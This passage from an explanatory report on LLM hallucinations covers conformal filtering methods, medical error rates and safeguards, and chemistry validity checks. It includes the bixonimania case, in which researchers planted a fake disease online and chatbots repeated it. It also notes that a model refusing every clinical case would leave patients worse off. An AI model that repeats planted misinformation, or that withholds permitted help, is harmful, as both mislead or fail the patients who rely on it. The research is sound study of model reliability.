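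The scores are a likely reason. Rehman and Yeh scored a claim by how similar its wording was to a retrieved document and how similar that document was to the question. Similarity is a weak guide to truth, because "pressure fell by 19 mmHg" resembles the trial report almost as closely as "pressure fell by 9 mmHg" does. The small sample added to the problem, since each set had only 60 questions, 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. With *n* = 30 and α = 0.05, the formula gives rank 30, so the filter used the highest of the 30 thresholds, and a single badly scored claim could determine it. The 100 repetitions behind the averages reshuffled the same 60 answers, so they add little evidence about other questions.

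Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge entailment produced scores as good as or better than those from large language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But they gave the system enough reference material to answer each question, and real searches often miss the decisive passage.

### When the assumptions fail

The argument about ranks requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A hospital breaks this assumption if it labels questions from cardiologists and then opens the system to patients. A developer breaks it by updating the model, because the labelled answers came from the old one. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the new data differed from the labelled data, or when they added distractors, material meant to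 mislead the system. They conclude that the labelled examples have to match the conditions of use closely. That is hard to arrange in science, where people ask most eagerly about the newest results.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, show how to keep the guarantee under kinds of shift that the operator specifies in advance, but they leave other kinds to future research. For any other shift, the operator has to notice the change and label new examples.

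The labels also have to be right, because the guarantee covers whatever the labeller counted as false. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels from paid crowd workers that they labelled the claims themselves, using Google to check them. They labelled a claim false if they could not verify it. That is cautious for biographies, but in research it would make the filter delete new findings and hypotheses.

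Most later studies needed thousands of labels and used language models to produce them. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models wrote some of the reference answers too, and only 201 of the several thousand questions had reference answers of the highest standard, which physicians wrote. Rehman and Yeh also used a single model both to write answers and to verify them. If a model labels its own false claims as supported, the thresholds are set too low and the true error rate is higher than the stated one.

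Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement and got an F1 score of 0.90. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as wrong, which makes a filter stricter than necessary but not unsafe. The comparison covered only 40 claims. In a specialised field, a guarantee based on one specialist's labels might not hold under another's, since the SciHal specialists often disagreed about difficult claims.

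### Guarantees for each kind of question

Cherian and colleagues confirmed that an average can hide uneven results. They filtered 8,516 biographies and grouped them by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the error rate was higher for obscure people, and readers are least able to notice mistakes about them.

To fix this, they let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic. A regression on the labelled examples estimates the threshold for each kind of question, and the guarantee then holds separately within every group the operator named beforehand. In the biographies, this meant deleting more about obscure people and less about famous ones. Without further assumptions about the data, the guarantee can hold for each individual question only if the filter deletes practically everything.

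The same paper has a second method that fixes how much of the answer to keep and lets the probability vary that what remains contains no false claim. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The standard filter had to delete almost the whole answer to reach a 90% probability. The second method kept nearly all of it and gave a probability of 63%. Across the medical questions, these probabilities ran from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated against the labels. The method does not settle whether a hospital should pass on medical advice with a 37% chance of an error, which a rule requiring 90% would forbid.

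Cherian and colleagues also trained a better score by combining four existing ones. At a fixed target of 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Naming the groups in advance is inconvenient when users can ask anything, so Rubashevskii and colleagues use an adaptive threshold instead. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the question and predicts how high the threshold will need to be. The method divides each claim's score by that prediction, then uses a separate set of labelled examples to set one ordinary conformal threshold for the rescaled scores. Because the network was not trained on those examples, the overall guarantee holds even if its predictions are bad, though the results are then less even across questions.

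The table gives the lowest and highest share of clean answers among eight categories when the target was 80%.

| Model | One threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73% to 86% | 79% to 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% to 88% | 78% to 81% |

With one threshold, Gemma's answers about artworks were free of false claims only 65% of the time, while its answers about films exceeded the target. The adaptive method fixed most of this imbalance without deleting more claims overall. But it didn't recover the correct claims that the standard method lost, and still removed about 82% of Mistral's. Setting a separate threshold for every category gave slightly more even results, so an operator who knows the categories and has a few hundred labelled answers in each may not need the neural network.

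### Chains of reasoning

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that derives two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. The standard filter deleted the second expression but kept the step that sets "these" equal, so the argument no longer made sense even though every remaining claim was true.

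Rubin-Toles and colleagues require every step to follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. They call this coherent factuality. The method works as follows:

1. A language model draws a graph of the answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it.
2. For every possible threshold, a program keeps the claims that pass and then removes any whose supporting claims are missing.
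3. For each labelled answer, people find the point at which loosening the threshold first lets in a set of claims that is false or incoherent.
4. The usual rank formula turns these points into one threshold for new answers.

On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered solutions were coherent and correct, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. The lower limit of the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the graph, as long as people label the resulting sets of claims directly. A bad graph only makes the filter delete the wrong steps. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs, had trouble with long solutions. The approach also doesn't suit biographies, which have no chain of reasoning, so the graphs for them were meaningless.

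A solution without errors can still lack an answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final result. Incomplete solutions can be returned to the model to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, this cut the share of wrong solutions from 28% to 10%. The same procedure with the standard filter lowered it only to 26%, presumably because a model can build on a coherent fragment more easily than on scattered true statements. The guarantee no longer applies to the completed solutions, since they contain new, unfiltered claims.

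The share of claims kept, 80% at a 90% target, falls at stricter targets. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that at targets above 90% the hand-made scores can make the filter delete up to 60% of the true claims. They trained a score to replace the hand-made ones. Ordinary training needs small changes in the score to produce small changes in the result, but a claim is either kept or deleted, so they used a smooth approximation of that choice during training. In use they returned to the original procedure, which preserves the guarantee. The learned score kept up to 141% more true claims on mathematics and up to 61% more on a mixed set of problems that included science. These best-case gains are relative, so a 141% gain on 20 claims would mean keeping about 48.

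All these methods only delete claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that tries to repair the reasoning as the model writes it. It checks each new step against fixed rules, such as conservation of energy and matching units, and uses a language model to judge whether the step makes sense. If a step fails, the system keeps the verified steps before it and generates another continuation. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with diagrams, 91.7% of its output was scientifically valid at α = 0.1, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 without the system. The system needed 2.3 times the computation and took 53 seconds per problem.

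Only 50.1% of final answers were correct, against 45.8% for GPT-4. A chain of steps can therefore break no physical law and still give the wrong answer, for instance because the model misread the diagram. The paper's figures need some caution, since it gives GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. A version of the system without the dependency graph also scored higher than the full system on both accuracy and validity, so the graph that is supposed to support the statistical guarantee doesn't seem to have improved the results on PhyX.

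### Controlling the proportion directly

A filter that treats one false claim in forty as a complete failure must be very strict. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) criticises conformal factuality for this rigidity. Mohri and Hashimoto had offered a variant that requires only a chosen fraction of the kept claims to be true, but found that it saved few claims from removal. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims in each biography because their scores were too poor to support a useful guarantee that there would be none. They suggest that allowing some false claims could be acceptable in a list of existing drugs that might treat a new disease, because the reader will check each suggestion anyway.

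The most direct approach is to bound the false discovery rate, the average proportion of false claims among those kept. This is difficult because a stricter score threshold can increase the proportion. Suppose an answer has three claims, a false one scored 0.95 and true ones scored 0.90 and 0.85. As the threshold rises, the false proportion goes from a third to a half to 100%, then drops to zero when no claims remain. Standard conformal methods for averages assume that a stricter threshold never increases the error, so they can select a threshold that appears to meet the bound but doesn't.

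*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by starting from the safest threshold, which deletes everything, and lowering it step by step. The procedure stops before the average false share across the labelled answers and the new one would exceed the target, assuming the worst case, in which everything kept in the new answer is false. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 10%, the false shares of all 100 answers can add up to at most 10. The new answer might add 1, which leaves at most 9 for the labelled answers, an average of about 9.1%.

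Prinster and colleagues tested the procedure on the medical questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo answers that Cherian and colleagues had collected. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims was at or below the target for every target they tried. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

The mathematical guarantee is a little weaker than the one for conformal factuality. The average false share is at most

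α + *K*ε,

where *K* limits how fast the false share can change as the threshold moves, and ε measures how much the chosen threshold shifts when one labelled example replaces another. Deleting a claim changes the false share in a jump, so it isn't obvious that a suitable *K* exists here, and the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. The labels are also the ones that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced, so "false" means unsupported by the reference answer in that model's judgement. As before, the bound is an average over questions and depends on the mix of questions staying the same.

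Limiting the average share of false claims is a looser guarantee than limiting the share of answers that contain any error. If every answer contained ten claims and one was false, the average share of false claims would be 10%, but every answer would contain an error. An operator who wants readers to rely on whole answers needs the stricter guarantee, while one whose readers check each claim separately may prefer the looser one because it requires deleting fewer claims.

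Neither bound limits what an answer leaves out. Kuwahara and colleagues adapt the method to limit omissions. Their procedure uses 100 documents with the important sentences marked to set a threshold at which a summary has a chosen probability of keeping at least a chosen fraction of the important sentences. They tested it on a range of material, including scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients. The summary is made of sentences copied from the document, so the guarantee no longer holds if a language model then rewrites them. Limiting omissions requires a low threshold and limiting false claims requires a high one, so an operator may be unable to do both if the scores are poor.

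### A tolerated rate in place of zero

A regulator who relied on any of these methods would have to replace a ban with a tolerated rate, chosen in advance. Setting α to zero puts the threshold at rank *n* + 1, which doesn't exist, so the only safe filter deletes everything. Smaller rates require more labelled answers, with at least 99 needed for 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%. With exactly those numbers, the filter has to use the highest threshold in the set, so an operator who wants to keep much of each answer will need many more.

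China's GB/T 45654-2025 already lets up to 10% of test answers fail. The standard only tests whether a service meets that rate, while a conformal filter adjusts the output to meet a rate. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 9 also gives a figure of 90%, but that figure applies to the model's confidence in each answer, not to an average over many.

A system can meet a statistical guarantee and still leave its user open to rules that punish a single error. Suppose a scientist bases a paper on ten filtered answers from a system that just meets a guarantee that 90% of its answers contain no false claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer contains a false claim is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Under arXiv's policy, the author could lose access for a year if one of those errors is a fabricated reference.

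Enforcing a limit against the developer would require a sample, because one false answer doesn't show that the rate is too high. If the limit were 10%, a system with a true rate of exactly 10% would still make false claims in 15 or more of 100 fresh answers about 7% of the time, so finding 15 wouldn't be clear evidence of a breach. The auditor would also have to count empty answers separately.

The regulator would also have to decide which errors to count. The standard methods treat a wrong trial location and a dose ten times too high as equally false. Cherian and colleagues' method allows a stricter error rate for higher-stakes questions, so a rule could tolerate 10% for general background and 1% for doses, as long as someone labels enough answers about doses to support the 1% limit.

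## What has been shown to work in medicine?

A regulator needs to know how often models make false medical claims now before it can set a tolerated rate. Published rates run from about 1% to 90%. Much of this spread comes from what researchers ask the models to do and what they count as an error, but the models themselves also differ. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* reports hallucinations in 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's analyses of what had gone wrong in treatment and in 61% of o3's.

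### Four tasks and their rates

Answering a patient's open question is the task closest to everyday use. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) put 24 questions about a sudden inflammation of the pancreas to five chatbots in April 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a preview version of Qwen3.6-Max. Gastroenterologists who did not know which model wrote each answer found hallucinations in 16 of the 120 answers (13%). Nine of the 16 came from DeepSeek and none from GPT-5.4, though with only 24 answers GPT-5.4's true rate could still be as high as 12%. Seven answers could have misled a patient, all at low risk. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues,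 testing older models, found unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions.

Models do much worse when a question contains a false premise, such as a request for details of a nonexistent treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something invented. Errors that could change a patient's treatment appeared in 27% of the answers to those 45 questions and in 2% of the answers to the rest. Counting all errors, 449 of the 500 answers (90%) contained a hallucination, mostly because of references that a program could not verify. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. None had web search, and none was new when tested in May and June 2026. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s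 disease* cites another study in which models elaborated on made-up clinical details in up to 82% of cases.

Models hallucinate at some of the highest rates when they read medical images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 60 X-rays, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans, using one telling image from each. Each model diagnosed every case twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms added. Two radiologists found that the models reported findings absent from the image in 1,875 of the 2,520 assessments (74.4%). Only 17.3% of the diagnoses were correct. Adding the patient information reduced the share of assessments with fabricated findings from 81.4% to 67.4%, but the models' explanations suggest that they were relying more on the text and less on the image.

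That study used models from the winter of 2024–25, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 51.7%. Newer models have not clearly done better. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucinations in 71.1% of GPT-5.1's descriptions of chest X-rays and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It counted them by matching keywords, a crude method, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' counts.

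The lowest hallucination rates come from summaries of a record given to the model. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Llama 3.3 70B summarise five kinds of medical text and found that the source did not support 4.4% to 8.5% of the sentences in the summaries. These rates look low partly because they are per sentence. The summaries of doctor–patient conversations were about 27 sentences long, so at 4.4% each contained just over one unsupported sentence on average. Bedi and colleagues cite one earlier study with a rate of 1–2% and another in which 42% of summaries had at least one hallucination.

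Studies also disagree about whether inferences count as hallucinations. If a patient mentions taking metformin for high blood sugar and the model's note says "diabetes", a strict check counts a hallucination because nobody said that word. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that the strict criteria behind earlier hallucination rates of 15% to 35% don't allow for this kind of ordinary clinical reasoning. The argument is sound, but a checker that allows inference has to distinguish the inferences a doctor would accept from those a doctor would reject.

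None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or the other models that now lead AA-Omniscience, which may do better.

### How much harm the errors could do

A single rate treats an untraceable reference and an invented treatment as equally bad. Allaf and Ozcan therefore sorted errors by what could happen if a clinician acted on them:

- A clinical error could change the treatment, as when a model describes a protocol that does not exist.
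- An operational error could waste time or money, as when a clinician tries to order a brace that nobody makes.
- An epistemic error makes the answer harder to check, as with a reference that no database contains.

The table gives the percentage of each model's 100 answers with each kind of error. One answer can have several.

| Model | Any | Clinical | Operational | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
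| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 | 17 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 | 15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 16 | 23 | 100 |

The models rank in nearly the same order by overall error rate as by clinical risk, although Allaf and Ozcan write that the two rankings differ. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places, and they are two answers apart on clinical errors. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points overall to 6 for clinical errors. With 100 questions, a 6-point gap is too small to tell any two models apart reliably. The 27-point gap mostly reflects how the models cite. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 references per answer, and the databases had no record of 49% of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, with no record of 16%. A hospital that picked a model by its overall rate would mainly be picking one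 that cites few references.

The overall figure of 13% for clinical errors is provisional, because Allaf and Ozcan drew up the tiers themselves and no outside clinician rated the answers. If every fault except a bad citation counted as clinical, the figure would be 44%. The scoring rules also exaggerate the effect of false premises, because they could record an invented protocol only when the question contained an invention.

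*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tested four newer models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions, shows more clearly that a model can invent fewer entries overall but more of the serious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall, so the better choice between them depends on whether a clinic is more concerned about invented medications or about invented entries of any kind. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the fewest entries on both measures, and Claude Opus 5 invented the most.

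Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, classify errors mainly by how the answer went wrong. Their seven categories are false or outdated facts, bad citations, faulty reasoning, ignoring or distorting the information supplied, unsafe recommendations, ignored instructions, and other inaccuracies. Only the category of unsafe recommendations is defined by harm. A false fact could be a wrong date or a lethal dose, and an ignored instruction need not involve a false claim. The categories can help a developer find the cause of an error, but a hospital would need something like the orthodontists' tiers to judge the risk.

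Pan and colleagues report hallucinations in more than 74% of answers from 15 models. They used 131 prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always hallucinated, so the figure measures performance on hard cases. They counted errors with a detector built from language models, which was right 82% of the time. The averages in the text are lower, at 62.6% for commercial models and 72.5% for open ones, perhaps because the 74% figure corrects for the detector's mistakes. Models that reason step by step hallucinated slightly more often than the others (68.7% against 64.7%) but made unsafe recommendations slightly less often (12.2% against 14%).

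### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The team wanted to see whether language models would filter out obvious misinformation, so it published two blog posts and two preprints about the condition, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

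The paper contained obvious clues that it was fake. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the funders included the Galactic Triad. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some answers responded to direct questions about the disease, and others to descriptions of symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after ruling out more likely explanations. Nobody measured how often this happened. The chatbots picked up the disease so quickly that at least some of them probably found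 it through web search rather than in their training data.

In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as genuine. The journal retracted the article in March 2026 because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision, according to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*).

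Suppose a chatbot had cited one of the preprints for the claim that blue light causes bixonimania. The preprint existed, its title matched the subject, and a program could have found the supporting sentence in it. The claim would also have passed an entailment check. A stricter rule that accepted only peer-reviewed journals would still have allowed claims about the disease during the 16 months between the journal article's publication and its retraction. Checking the full preprint might have revealed the admission in its methods section, but someone who meant to deceive readers would leave that out.

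### What an answer leaves out

Checks of stated claims also cannot detect when an answer omits a necessary test or warning. To score omissions, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer would contain. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) for 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and for 1,000 variants of those cases. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm.

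The latest version of the study includes tests from May and June 2026. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. A model that declined every case would therefore comply with a ban on false claims, but it would leave patients worse off than the least accurate model would if nobody else stepped in. In practice, a doctor who got no answer would usually ask someone else.

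*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance. All six models tested scored higher on average for harm from omissions than for harm from what they said. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful statements. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so favouritism may have affected the ranking. Favouritism is less likely to explain the imbalance, because Opus showed it too.

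### The evidence for safeguards

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to reduce hallucinations in health care. Some studies covered more than one method.

| Method | Studies | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 18 | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs (networks of linked medical facts) | 12 | 25–45% |
| The model checks its own answer | 10 | 20–35% |
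| Specialised training | 10 | 15–25% |
| Human review | 7 | 85–95% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | 7 | 20–40% |

The review presents these figures as reductions in hallucinations. They are relative, so a 40% reduction would lower a 13% error rate to about 8%. The figure for red teaming seems to measure improvement in finding hallucinations, which prevents them only if someone then fixes the system.

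The evidence behind the table is fairly weak. Of the 44 studies, Basu and Huynh rated 11 as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Most reported no standard measurements, and they differed too much to combine in a meta-analysis. Seven of the 44 were reviews, so the same experiment may count more than once. The search ended in April 2025, before the release of most models now in use.

Later reviews have not filled the gap. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) includes 21 sources from a search up to July 2026, only five of which tested anything. In the Alzheimer's review, two of 11 studies measured hallucinations, and none followed a system in clinical use.

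#### Retrieval from vetted sources

The best recent evidence for retrieval comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested four clinical products that search medical sources before answering. These had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outperformed four leading general-purpose models. The products may also differ from the general models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. A prompt that encouraged complete answers helped the general models but made the clinical products worse.

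A urology study by Sriram and colleagues, summarised by Heydari and Alavi, tested retrieval more directly. Adding retrieval improved the answers to 88.5% of 150 questions, and an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it.

The urology system also declined to answer a question about "Aadhises", another invented disease. The same mechanism could explain both this refusal and the apparently opposite result with bixonimania. A system that relies on its documents can refuse when they contain nothing about a disease, but it will probably repeat a false paper if it finds one, so the protection depends on how reliable the documents are.

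Retrieval also works less well for rare diseases because there is less to find about them. Allaf and Ozcan expect retrieval to reduce bad references but doubt that it would stop a model from accepting a false premise, and they did not test this.

#### Citation checks and restricted answers

In at least 231 of the 449 faulty answers in the orthodontic data, the only fault was a reference that the program had not verified. A perfect citation check could have dealt with all of these, but it would not have corrected any clinical errors.

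A real check also needs separate results for "not found" and "not checked". Allaf and Ozcan's broad count included 78 answers only because a database request had failed. When a lookup succeeded and found nothing, the result seemed dependable. They rechecked 143 digital identifiers from answers in which the program had verified nothing, and none existed.

A missing source is much weaker evidence that a number is wrong. The program flagged 53 answers for unsourced figures. The two orthodontists judged that nine contained a wrong value and 36 were acceptable. They could not decide about the other eight.

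Another safeguard is to make the model choose from a fixed list, such as the standard codes hospitals assign to operations. The evidence for this in medicine is indirect. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compared five set-ups of one model on surgeons' reports of brain tumour operations. Two set-ups produced 105 and 51 hallucinated codes, and the other three produced 8, 2 and 6. Overall, for every 100 operations, 18.8 codes did not exist and 15.6 existed but meant something else. A closed list would rule out the nonexistent codes, which were about 55% of these errors. The rest would still pass, as caffeine's registry number did in the aspirin record.

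#### CARE

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built, uses conformal prediction to decide which parts of a summary a clinician should review. It leaves the draft intact and looks for omissions as well as hallucinations:

1. GPT-5 labels a set of existing summaries. It marks the sentences that the source does not support, and the important sentences in the source that the summary leaves out.
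2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores each sentence five times for support, importance and coverage.
3. The labels set thresholds for those scores.
4. In a new summary, CARE flags sentences with low support. In the source, it highlights sentences that seem both important and missing.

In the main test, Bedi and colleagues set both error limits at 15%. On average, no more than 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged hallucination. For omissions, CARE should miss at most 15% on average, with 95% confidence that the chosen thresholds meet this limit. The team had to set the importance and coverage thresholds together. When they set the first and then added the second without recalibrating, CARE missed 19% to 50% of omissions, because the extra filter removed sentences that the first threshold had correctly caught.

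| Source text | Summary flagged | Hallucinations caught | Source highlighted | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 14% | 88% | 29% | 89% |
| Hospital stays | 14% | 86% | 62% | 90% |
| Radiology findings | 24% | 83% | 26% | 90% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 23% | 95% | 66% | 91% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 86% | 72% | 92% |

Both error rates stayed within the limit on all five kinds of text. For hallucinations, the number of false alarms seems tolerable. Based on the published rates, roughly a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported, and a clinician has only a few to read. Rejecting every doubtful summary would have discarded 28% to 84% of all summaries.

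Omissions take much more reading to find. For long records, CARE highlights about two thirds of the source, so the reader saves little of the time a summary is supposed to save. Even then, it missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents, because the limit applies to the average share missed and not to each document.

The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled 46 documents, CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences they marked (88%). For omissions from conversations, the miss rate was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so whether CARE met its limit depended on which clinician's labels were used. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also miss the same errors. In a simulation where labelling errors matched the judge's mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%.

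#### Clinician review

Human review has by far the largest figure in Basu and Huynh's table, 85–95%, but its meaning is unclear. They present it as a reduction in hallucinations in the table but as the accuracy of the reviewed output in the text. If 20% of a model's answers were wrong, a 90% reduction would leave 2% wrong, whereas 90% accuracy would leave 10% wrong.

Direct tests suggest that reviewers miss a lot. In a small randomised study, three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with CARE's help. The clinicians themselves found 50.4% of the important omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. CARE's highlights raised the share they either found or were shown to 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without CARE.

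However, clinicians edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them, and omissions fell by similar amounts with and without CARE, according to an automatic check.

Wu and colleagues saw a related problem in a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote treatment plans for six cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those limited to conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had given them, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had added those recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model's.

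## What has been shown to work in chemistry?

Software can check more of a chemical claim than of a medical one, because chemists have a formal notation for much of their subject. A program can't tell from the words "the patient improved" whether the statement is true, but it can check a written structure or reaction against rules without consulting any papers. In ordinary molecules, a carbon atom forms four bonds, an oxygen atom two and a hydrogen atom one. Rings have to close, and a reaction has to end with the same atoms it started with.

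### SMILES and RDKit

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms written next to each other are bonded. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen, because the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the bonds that remain free. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO`. The first carbon has one bond to its neighbour, so it carries three hydrogens. The second has two bonds to its neighbours, so it carries two, and the oxygen carries one.

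RDKit is a free software toolkit that turns a SMILES string into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. It can then count atoms, calculate the mass or search for a particular group of atoms. If the string doesn't describe a possible molecule, RDKit returns an error.

Checking a reaction is mostly counting. Ethanol and acetic acid react to give ethyl acetate, a common solvent, and water:

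C2H6O + C2H4O2 → C4H8O2 + H2O.

In a balanced reaction, each side has the same atoms, for example four carbon, ten hydrogen and three oxygen. If a model turned those ingredients into a product with five carbons, a program that counts atoms would catch the error. But chemists often leave by-products such as water out of written reactions, so a program that required balance would reject many sound ones.

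### What 100% validity is worth

Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, gave language models descriptions of molecules and asked for their SMILES. They sorted the invalid strings into six types according to RDKit's error messages. The examples here are simpler than the ones models produce.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
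| Syntax | The string contains something that is not SMILES | `CCX` |
| Unclosed ring | A ring digit has no partner | `C1CCCC` |
| Parentheses | A bracket is missing or surplus | `CCO)` |
| Bond already exists | The string joins the same two atoms twice | `C1C1` |
| Aromaticity | An atom has the lower-case letter reserved for certain rings but is not in such a ring | `cCO` |
| Valence | An atom has too many bonds | `CO(C)C`, where oxygen has three |

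RDKit reported a parentheses error for about half of the invalid strings and a valence error for another 22%. It reports only the first error it finds, so a string can have others.

One way to avoid all six is to write molecules in SELFIES. In this notation, every sequence of permitted symbols stands for a valid molecule, because the decoding rules adjust anything impossible. If a symbol specifies a double bond where an atom has room for only a single one, the decoder makes it a single bond. But when Tao and colleagues had GPT-4 write SELFIES, it produced the right molecule much less often than it did in SMILES, probably because its training data contained far less SELFIES.

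Their own method, SmiSelf, lets the model write SMILES and repairs the result:

1. A forgiving parser reads the invalid string, skips surplus brackets and builds a graph, even if some atoms have too many bonds.
2. A program converts the graph to SELFIES.
3. Reading the SELFIES back removes the impossible bonds.
4. The program writes the repaired molecule as SMILES.

The same study also gave GPT-3.5 RDKit as a tool for correcting GPT-4's invalid strings. GPT-3.5 received each string with the description, proposed a correction and tested it with RDKit, repeating this until the string passed or the attempts ran out.

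| Method | Valid molecules | Exactly the right molecule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes SMILES | 89.9% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 writes SELFIES | 100% | 17.9% |
| SMILES, corrected by GPT-3.5 with RDKit | 98.1% | 28.0% |
| SMILES, repaired by SmiSelf | 100% | 28.2% |

SmiSelf made every string valid, but only about one repair in fifty produced the molecule that the description called for. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer for a tetralin with three methyl groups was correct except for a surplus bracket at the end, so deleting the bracket was enough. Most repairs turned an obviously broken answer into a wrong one that looks fine, so the chemist no longer has an invalid string as a warning, much like the operator of an enforced JSON schema. The tool loop has the same weakness, since RDKit's feedback to GPT-3.5 covered only whether a string was a molecule, not whether it was the right one.

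Repair helps more when there are many right answers. Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for new members of a chemical family, the acrylates, after showing it a few examples. Only 23% of its strings were valid, and 19% were acrylates. After repair, all were valid and 83% were acrylates. The model had evidently learned what an acrylate looks like but was making errors in the syntax of the strings.

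### Ethanol and dimethyl ether

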